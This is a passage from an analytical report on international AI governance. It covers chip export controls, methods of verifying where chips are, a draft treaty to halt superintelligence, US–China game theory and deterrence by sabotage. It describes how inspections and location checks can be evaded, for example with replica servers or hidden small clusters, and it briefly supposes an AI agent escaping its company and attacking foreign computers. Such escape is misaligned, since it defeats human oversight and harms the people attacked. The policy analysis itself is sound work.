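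The declaration creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out. The State Department announced in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent (*Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain*, 2026).

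The declaration therefore sets no penalty for a member that lets chips leak to a smuggler. A member whose developers stopped testing their models would not even breach it, because its commitments concern theft, dependence and sabotage. The pact could still be useful later. Japan makes chipmaking equipment, South Korea makes the memory that AI chips need, and Singapore and the Emirates are hubs for trade and data centres, so a penalty based on chips would need all of them. But China is unlikely to see such a group as a neutral judge of safety. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the group an "exclusive small circle".

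### Keeping a lead or rewarding safety

American chip controls are mainly meant to preserve a military and technological lead. They may make the world safer if the leading country is also the more careful one, or if a larger lead gives that country's developers time for testing. But they give a Chinese developer no reason to do safety work, because its access depends on where it is based.

In the ten-developer example, a developer loses 6 by contributing. A ban on a whole country leaves that loss unchanged, and so does selling chips to everyone. Now suppose access to chips is worth *A*, and a supplier cuts off developers that inspectors find in violation. If *p* is again the chance of catching a cheat and *q* the chance of a false positive, contributing pays when

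(*p* − *q*)*A* > 6.

With *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.1, access must be worth more than 12. For a frontier developer, access is probably worth far more than the safety work costs, so conditional access could be very powerful.

Conditional access has already changed what some companies do. G42, a technology company in the Emirates, said in December 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware to protect its relationships with American suppliers. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it the following April. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lets approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment if they keep inventory logs and report twice a year. In both cases the buyer had to satisfy the US government about security, and security requirements are easier to specify than requirements for safe AI development.

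In *Chips for Peace* (2024), Cullen O'Keefe proposed an agreement in which member states would regulate their own frontier AI developers for safety and share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out. Members would use export controls and other tools to stop non-members from undercutting them. His proposal resembles the one by Trager, Harack and colleagues to withhold specialised chips from uncertified countries, but it gives poorer states a clearer reward for joining.

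Rewarding developers with chips can make AI more dangerous. A developer that earns 100,000 chips through good conduct can use them to build a more capable system, and Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper compute for one competitor can intensify a race. The supplier also loses most of its leverage once it has delivered the chips. Renting out computing power would be safer than selling hardware, because the supplier could cut off access after a violation. The defence bill's remote-access licences could eventually serve this purpose, although the bill's sponsors want them to keep China out.

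The promise of access must also be credible. A Chinese developer that expects Washington to refuse it chips no matter what it does will not adopt safety measures to earn them. The H200 approvals also weaken the incentive, because companies that can get chips through a commercial deal have less reason to accept inspections in exchange. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to speed up those approvals.

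### Ways to find out where chips are

Any bargain over chips requires a way to check that they stay with the approved buyer. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) reviewed methods that officials could introduce within about a year. The table gives their ratings for the methods that check location, along with the main weakness of each.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main weakness |
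|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Forged papers and hidden owners |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | Expensive, and companies can stage evidence |
| Fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive during setup | Fake video |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | Fake video |
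| Random requests to return chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register of chips and staff abroad |
| Timing a chip's replies | Novel | High | Not invasive | Works only once chips are installed and online |

Document checks trace a sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final data centre through licences, shipping records and warehouse logs. They can catch an American company selling directly to a banned customer, but are much weaker further down the supply chain, where many small resellers operate. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers are not liable for what a reseller does unless they know it plans to divert the chips or ignore warning signs that it does. The reseller is liable, but American prosecutors may need another country to extradite its staff.

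An inspector who visits a data centre can compare serial numbers with the records, but a determined company may prepare for the visit. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a site with non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and confirming that the equipment works.

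Return requests avoid the problem of owners preparing a site for inspection. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If an owner has diverted a share *f* of its chips, the chance that *n* requests include at least one missing chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If a tenth of a large stock is missing, ten requests would expose the owner 65% of the time, and thirty would 96% of the time.

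The disruption to honest owners should be small. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, the operator already replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults. BIS could also lend a spare while it examines the original. But BIS would first need a register of who owns each chip, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

BIS is too small to do all this itself. The administration requested $450 million for it in the 2027 financial year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave a shortfall. They suggest accrediting private auditors, but no such system exists yet. If exporters chose and paid these auditors, the auditors would have an incentive to report leniently, as Duflo and colleagues found pollution auditors did in Gujarat.

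### Timing a chip's replies

The timing method relies on the time a signal takes to travel. Many advanced chips contain a unique secret key that lets them prove their identity. A *landmark server* at a known location sends the chip a fresh challenge, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. It has to travel both ways, so a chip that answers a server in *t* milliseconds can be at most 100*t* km away. A 10-millisecond round trip therefore places the chip within 1,000 km of the server. No signal can exceed the speed of light, about 300 km per millisecond, so a more cautious limit for the same round trip is 1,500 km.

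| Round trip | Maximum distance at fibre speed | Maximum distance at the speed of light |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

A chip that sends a genuine reply to a landmark server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds cannot be in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan. Even Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, and a signal travelling at the speed of light could not get there and back in that time. The reply would not reveal whether the chip was in Singapore or Malaysia, which may not matter for an export ban but would if the licence named a particular building. A server closer to China also has to be closer to the chip. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the reply arrived within about a millisecond.

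A fast reply is strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, because cables rarely run straight, busy networks delay messages, and the chip needs time to compute its answer. Suppose a chip is 500 km from the server, the cable route is 750 km long, and the equipment adds 1 millisecond. The reply takes 8.5 milliseconds, which shows only that the chip is within 850 km.

Repeated measurements remove some of this error, because only the fastest reply matters. If congestion delays each reply independently with a probability of one in five, the chance that it delays ten in a row is about one in ten million. Repetition does not help when the cable always takes a long detour, but adding landmark servers does, since the chip must lie within the permitted distance of every server.

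False alarms could still be common because most chips are where they should be. Suppose owners have diverted 1% of a million exported chips, and the check flags 95% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 9,500 diverted chips and 9,900 legitimate ones, so more than half of the alarms would be false. Avellar and Grunewald sensibly treat an alarm as a reason for a video check or a visit. Cutting off customers based on timing alone would punish too many honest owners.

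The system would be cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The top of that range is about the price of 400 H100s. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

The method is inexpensive but not yet mature. A chip cannot respond while it is in a crate, so diversion before installation goes unnoticed until the chip fails to appear online. A skilled operator might also distort the measurements or compromise a landmark server. Avellar and Grunewald propose addressing these problems with a register of each chip's approved location and a dense network of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion.

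### The proposed tracking law

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026, and lawmakers worked to include it in the defence bill. The committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on exported chips. The mechanism must be able to reveal illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable".

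That version lets the department choose the mechanism. The options include inspections, statements by the companies themselves and timed replies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice matters because a company willing to smuggle chips will also be willing to sign a false statement. Rehman adds that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be random, which could give a cheat time to prepare.

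The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's support for the bill is a reason for some caution, but the H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work make his account believable.

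### The order to Anthropic

The United States has also used export controls against an American developer. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models. Goldstein, writing days later, says the department cited "undefined national security concerns". Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July.

The episode shows how quickly a government can act when it controls access to a model instead of the chips behind it. Anthropic's models were back in use 19 days after the order, while the European Commission normally has to give a developer at least 21 days to reply before it imposes a fine. Speed would be valuable if someone had just discovered a dangerous ability in a model, and officials may have had secret evidence that justified the decision.

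As an incentive for safety, though, the order was badly designed. A penalty deters only if *p* exceeds *q*, and a developer that does not know which conduct led to an order cannot judge either number. It therefore cannot tell which safety measure would protect it, but it does learn to stay on good terms with officials. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and a Lawfare analysis published in October called the result a de facto licensing system.

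Government discretion can also discourage companies from being open about risks. Anthropic published a report on the dangers of self-improving AI on 4 June, eight days before the order. Nothing public shows that the report caused the order, but without a stated reason, other companies may suspect that being open about risks invites penalties. Goldstein describes a history of conflict between Anthropic and the national security establishment, so some will instead suspect retaliation for that conflict. The government could reduce both suspicions by publishing its criteria, giving its reasons within a short deadline and allowing a quick appeal, and it could still suspend a model in an emergency.

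If Washington can abruptly cut a foreign country's citizens off from an American model, a promise of access in exchange for safety commitments is worth less to that country's government. The government also has more reason to develop its own models and chips.

### Smuggling and Chinese chips

Smuggling already weakens the controls. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s in one place, they could complete a training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in three months. But they were probably spread among many buyers, which makes them much less useful for a single large run.

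That estimate is so wide that a supplier cannot tell how much its penalty hurts, since a country may have received 10,000 smuggled chips or 300,000. Location checks would narrow the range for new chips, but older ones may lack the necessary software. The checks also cannot show who is using a chip. A banned developer in Beijing could rent a server in Malaysia that is where its licence says it should be. An agreement on safety would therefore also need ways to verify what chips are used for.

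China's own production is a more lasting limit. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have provided less than an eighth of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone held at the end of 2025. Denying China foreign chips was therefore still a serious penalty at the time.

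Access to US chips will become a weaker incentive if Chinese production grows, and the controls themselves encourage that growth. A Chinese developer that cannot rely on Nvidia has a strong reason to buy from Huawei, whose sales then fund better chips. This demand for substitutes makes non-compliance cheaper, whereas under the ozone treaty it made compliance cheaper. The defence bill's measures on chipmaking equipment are meant to slow this process, but they depend on allies that would lose sales. China can also retaliate, since it dominates the processing of rare earths that many industries need. Beijing denounced the equipment measures as a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers moved to add them to the bill in July (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

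### Why compute is a weak measure of capability

Chip-based rules assume that more computing power means a more capable model. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms have contributed most to the recent growth in capability. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Outside estimates of the computing used to train them had typically been too high.

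A model can therefore be among the world's most capable and still fall below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's and New York's laws. The EU's lower threshold is more likely to cover it, and the European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk on other grounds.

A fixed compute threshold becomes less useful every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations to train will take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

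| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for a three-month run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 900 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |

After two years, a developer could train the model on about 110 ordinary eight-chip servers. Smugglers could supply that many, and customs would struggle to notice. The number of chips needed might fall more slowly, because some efficient methods work well only at large scale and others may stay secret. Even so, denying chips looks much better at delaying a given capability than at preventing it permanently. The delay is worthwhile if developers use the time for safety research, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a faster-rising safety threshold makes restraint more attractive.

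Chips remain important for the pace of research. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for research, since researchers need chips to test ideas. Goldstein quotes a prediction from Anthropic's June report that once AI builds its own successors, progress will depend "entirely" on the availability of compute. A developer with many chips can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, even if each model it trains is small.

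This suggests regulating developers by the total computing power they control as well as by the size of their training runs. A company with a million H100s could complete about 31 runs of 10²⁶ operations every three months, and under this rule it could not escape oversight by making each run more efficient. The rule would still miss the small developer that catches up two years later with 900 chips. Regulators would have to test what that developer's model can do, and by then it would be too late to deny the developer chips.

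## A draft treaty on superintelligence and US–China verification

Chip controls cannot stop a developer that has learned to train a powerful model with a few hundred chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) therefore proposes to control chips, training runs and research together. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues wrote it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence. Their draft treaty defines *superintelligence* as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign it.

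### What members would give up

The draft limits AI training by the number of operations it takes.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

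These limits are strict, since developers had already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. People could still use those models, so a company like OpenAI would keep its current products but could not build better ones.

Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster larger than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility open to monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a larger centre and use them remotely.

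The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think the treaty would fail without these limits. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in four years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve what now takes 8 × 10²⁵.

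Members would have to punish researchers who broke the ban, but they could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the International Science and Technology Center kept former weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each of them $1 million a year to switch would cost $5 billion a year, roughly what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024. That seems cheap compared with policing 5,000 unemployed experts, although others could still learn the same skills.

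### Who decides and who punishes

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty. Both would have to agree to any decision, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that handles daily work. Other members could suggest amendments, but the Council could ignore their suggestions and amend the treaty without their consent.

Penalties would rise in steps, much like Ostrom's graduated sanctions:

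1. A member accused of a violation has five days to explain itself.
2. The Council can order a *challenge inspection* of a suspected site, which must open within 24 hours. Each country can face up to 20 of these a year.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions.
4. As a last resort, any member can take "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes.

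The second and third steps have a serious flaw because the Council acts by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory or a finding against itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which inspired this part of the draft, avoids the problem by letting an inspection go ahead unless three quarters of its council vote to stop it. An AI treaty could let each great power demand a fixed number of inspections that the other cannot refuse.

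The fourth step has the opposite problem, because a country could attack first and face the Council's review afterwards. The draft also treats any unauthorised training run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This makes a violation easier to prove but would be dangerous if the evidence were wrong.

### Whether restraint is rational for both powers

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. An article in Fortune (2026) compares the situation to a *stag hunt*, in which two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. Each hunter prefers to cooperate if the other will, so they mainly need confidence in each other. China-US Focus instead describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side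 gains by defecting whatever the other does.

The right description depends on how dangerous racing is. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a country, losing is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −100. If both countries hold back, each gets 0. If either races, a disaster happens with probability *d*. If both race, they are equally likely to win.

| Chance of disaster | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back | Detection rate needed to deter a secret project |
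|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.9 | −1 | −10.9 | No level is enough | 90% |
| 5% | 4.5 | −5 | −14.5 | No level is enough | 47% |
| 10% | −1 | −10 | −19 | 90% | None |
| 20% | −12 | −20 | −28 | 40% | None |

At a 10% risk, the situation is a stag hunt, and holding back is the better choice if the probability that the rival will also hold back is above (1 − *d*)/10*d*, or 90%. Wagman likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. At a 5% risk, the situation is a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the better choice even if the rival is certain to hold back. But if the rival would respond to a secret project by racing too, a 47% chance of early detection would be enough to deter a side from starting one.

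This is a good argument for verification, but it depends on both governments believing that the danger is substantial. In the discussion of *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, one contributor notes that if the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing, both sides may prefer to race when the risk is very low. In the example, raising the value of winning to 12 makes them prefer a race at any risk below about 1%. No inspection system would help then, because neither side would want the agreement.

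The example also assumes equal rivals. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning, its expected payoff from a race with a 5% risk of disaster would be 0.7, so it would rather race than pause. China's would be −10.7, so it would much prefer to pause. An article in Lawfare similarly argues that a truce makes more sense the closer the race is. A country that is far ahead would have to be more frightened of disaster, or receive something in return, to agree to a pause.

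### Whether each country would join and comply

If the United States joined, it would give up its lead and accept losses for its technology companies and financial markets. With an 80% chance of winning the race, it would gain from the treaty only if it put the risk of disaster above about 6%. As a member, it would face little formal punishment because of its veto. Its main reason to comply would be that China would resume the race if it caught the United States cheating.

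The same reason would apply to China, but China might find the treaty easier to join. Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for human-level general intelligence. The draft allows most industrial uses. It would also approve chip sales between members by default, so China could buy the chips that Washington now withholds. The United States could still veto sales of chipmaking equipment, and American inspectors would work in Chinese data centres.

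Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib therefore recommends that Washington be ready to threaten China with throttling, and to give that up in exchange for a mutual agreement to pace AI. The draft treaty's equal limits and equal votes would appeal more to Beijing, but less to Americans who want to stay ahead.

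A country with few chips would give up little by joining, but it would have no vote. Members could buy and keep AI chips. Outsiders could not buy them and would risk sanctions or attack, but the draft would still let them rent monitored chips in member countries. Suppose owning chips is worth 5 to a small country, renting them is worth 4, and the inspections and lost independence that come with membership take away 2. The country would get 3 by joining and 4 by staying out. If members also refused to rent to outsiders, staying out would be worth 0, so joining would be better. Scher and colleagues mention this stricter rule as an option.

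Small countries might have another reason to hesitate to join. A member has to report the location of its chips, which makes them easier for others to disable. A member that leaves must give 12 months' notice and surrender or destroy its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. This rule is understandable, since North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. But it also makes joining much riskier for a government that does not trust the United States or China.

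Nearly all of these countries would eventually need to join the treaty. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

### Finding hidden chips

Each country would also need to know that the other had not kept a secret data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement of a chip agreement into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding hidden ones, and preventing misuse of monitored ones. They reviewed eight proposals and found that most attention has gone to preventing misuse. They expect that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, finding hidden chips will be the first task to fail.

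The table shows why. Its times are based on the draft's assumed chip speed, which is about 2.5 times the speed in the earlier H100 calculations because the draft counts faster, less precise arithmetic.

| H100s in a hidden cluster | Approximate power | Time to complete 10²⁴ operations | How hard it is to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 28 hours | Probably fairly easy |
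| 1,000 | 1 MW | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 100 kW | 4 months | Probably quite hard |
| 16 | 16 kW | 2 years | Does not need to be declared |

Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore go unnoticed among ordinary buildings and complete a forbidden run in less than two weeks. One such run would probably not produce superintelligence, because the limit is deliberately low, but a country could repeat it or use the cluster to test forbidden methods.

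Sales records can help governments find AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. If governments failed to find 1% of the 4.5 million, the missing chips could fill 45 clusters of 1,000.

The draft also encourages employees to report violations, by offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families and canceling any contract that forbids such reports. Under the calculation used earlier for company employees, if each of 200 people on a secret project had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. If fear of the state cut each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 18%. Whistleblowers would therefore be a weaker check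 on governments whose citizens fear them most.

Tracking new chips looks much more manageable because few factories make them. If it works, governments will need to search for hidden chips mainly when the treaty begins, which is a strong reason to start keeping records now, before anyone agrees to a pause.

### Checking what chips are used for

Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn almost nothing about its calculations without special tools. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers from China and several other countries, discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. The examples in the table come mostly from other proposals, and some methods could fit more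 than one row.

| Approach | Examples | What it could detect | What a rival might learn | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Inspectors, staff interviews | Undeclared chips, false records, forbidden research | Building layouts, staff roles, perhaps trade secrets | Long used in nuclear inspections, but weak at checking calculations |
| Proofs | Cryptographic proofs, repeating declared work | A model or training run that differs from the declared one | Ideally only whether the claim is true | Limited use today; not ready for the most sensitive work |
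| Infrastructure | Power meters, slower network links, controls built into chips | Training disguised as ordinary use; chips running when they should be off | Patterns of activity, perhaps weaknesses to exploit | Simple sensors exist; secure chip controls may take two to five years |

Chips constantly exchange large amounts of data when they train a model together, but much less when they run a finished model for customers. If inspectors allow only slow connections between groups of chips, the owner can still sell AI services but will struggle to train a large model. New methods of training over slow connections would defeat this check, so the draft treaty bans research on them.

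A data centre reports what its chips computed, and inspectors can catch false records by repeating a sample of that work to see whether they get the same result. The sample has to be large because a centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a forbidden run in about 3 hours, or 0.4% of a month. If inspectors repeated 100 short stretches of the month's work, chosen at random, they would have a 32% chance of checking part of that run. They would need about 600 stretches to reach 90%. Continuous power and network measurements would help them choose which stretches to repeat.

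A rival that repeats a company's work could also steal its model. Cryptography offers a way to avoid this. As another article in Lawfare explains, one country can run an agreed program on its private data and prove that it did so correctly, while the other sees only the answer. The program might check whether a training run stayed below the limit. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds such tools, lists other narrow claims of this kind, such as that a data centre is running a specific model that passed certain tests.

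Some recent Nvidia chips can already protect data this way for less sensitive work. For state secrets, *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin School, suggests installing special-purpose verification hardware in each country's data centres and building a separate, jointly checked centre to do the private calculations. Both countries would have to trust that centre's chips, which would take a lot of joint engineering. According to the report, AI in weapons will probably be much harder to verify, for political as well as technical reasons.

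*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but that physical inspections can often take their place. If inspections left too much doubt, the draft treaty would require the owner to switch the chips off. This would solve the verification problem but make joining the treaty less attractive, so better verification tools would encourage countries to join as well as help with compliance.

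The draft assumed that inspectors could concentrate on training, because in August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were probably not capable enough to contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is now less plausible. In 2026, Anthropic's central estimate was that AI had almost doubled the speed of the company's research. A country could now obey every training limit while using older models to design better ones. To detect this, inspectors would have to check what people were asking those models to do, which is harder than monitoring training and would expose more secrets.

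### What missile inspections achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections while they were still enemies. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned their land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, and they had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. Each side could carry out 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five, and 10 a year for the last five. Neither side could veto these inspections, which totaled 185 per side over thirteen years. The draft AI treaty's limit of 20 a year would allow 260 in the same time, but only if the Council approved each one.

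Each country could also station inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for the full thirteen years. The inspectors could weigh vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, and X-ray some of them, but they could not enter the plant. This let them check what came out without seeing how the factory worked. Similar checks at a data centre could count the chips going in and out, but they would be less useful for detecting forbidden training, because a model can be sent out over a network or stay in the data centre.

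The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied the charge, and by then there were no treaty inspectors to help settle the dispute. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. An AI treaty would need inspections for as long as its limits lasted.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) looks at three kinds of nuclear agreement and argues that, with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI agreements would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors managed. It recommends developing secure ways to inspect chips and setting up an incomplete system early, with the legal authority to close its gaps quickly when governments want to. This seems more realistic than waiting for perfect technology, especially if the first commitments are modest.

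### Where US–China relations stand

The US and Chinese governments held their first official meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but it achieved little. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that foreign ministry officials, rather than technical experts, led the Chinese delegation. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the two sides negotiated only how and when to announce this, since each already favoured the policy for its own reasons.

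After a summit in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a new dialogue on AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* pointed out that Washington had not yet issued a matching statement. Washington issued one after Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, compares the two governments' accounts. The American account announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The Chinese account said the countries could continue their dialogue and that "AI must be kept under human control".

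Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel includes verification or penalties. Lonergan therefore compares them to the confidence-building measures of the Cold War, which were voluntary steps to reduce misunderstandings. Both could still be valuable. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese computers, a quick explanation might keep Beijing from treating the accident as a deliberate attack.

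In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress. The think tank recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification. In China, Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that developers should prove their safety claims to outsiders, and that cryptography can let them do so without revealing a model's weights or data.

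Leaders have also given reasons not to slow down. Lonergan quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan as calling on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. Vice President JD Vance told an interviewer he did not know whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, because China might not do the same (AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). Better verification could at least address that objection. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead, but that September Amodei's plan proposed extending coordination to China as far as verification allows.

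Less ambitious cooperation may be easier. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the two countries can still make the race safer, and that the United States need not trust China or share its frontier models to benefit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the two countries exchange limited information about new threats and ways to detect dangerous abilities, and each uses it to improve its own safeguards. This would avoid most of the verification problem, but it would not remove either country's incentive to race.

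Critics of engagement say Beijing has a history of dissembling in arms control and will use the talks to complain about export controls, ChinaFile reports. That history is a good reason to insist on verification, but a weaker one to assume that China would never accept it, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already inspects nuclear facilities there. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path* suggests that China's civil nuclear regulation could be a useful precedent for AI, although Chinese regulators often lack the independence or power to enforce even national law.

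### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A country that cannot get an agreement might threaten to sabotage its rival's AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that such threats could deter states from seeking AI dominance. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. Sabotage could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and escalate, if necessary, to strikes on data centres.

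Unlike a treaty, this threat doesn't require consent, so it can apply to a country that refuses to join any agreement. The penalty could also be very severe. The protective actions in Scher and colleagues' draft are a version of the same idea, with rules about when a country may act and when it must stop. They cite as precedents the Stuxnet computer worm, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, and the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025.

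Critics object that it would be hard to know when to act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but a dangerous AI project may look like any other until late in its development. METR and Anthropic disagreed about a warning threshold even with the same internal data, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know much less. Suppose 5% of the projects an agency watches are real attempts to build superintelligence, and the agency raises an alarm for 80% of those and 10% of the rest. Only 30% of its alarms would be correct, so a government that acted on every alarm would mostly attack harmless projects.

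Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous, because a project might succeed or copy its model to other sites in the meantime. Bombing a data centre destroys chips but does not erase backups elsewhere or what researchers have learned. The threat of bombing would also encourage developers to hide and disperse their computers, which would make later verification harder.

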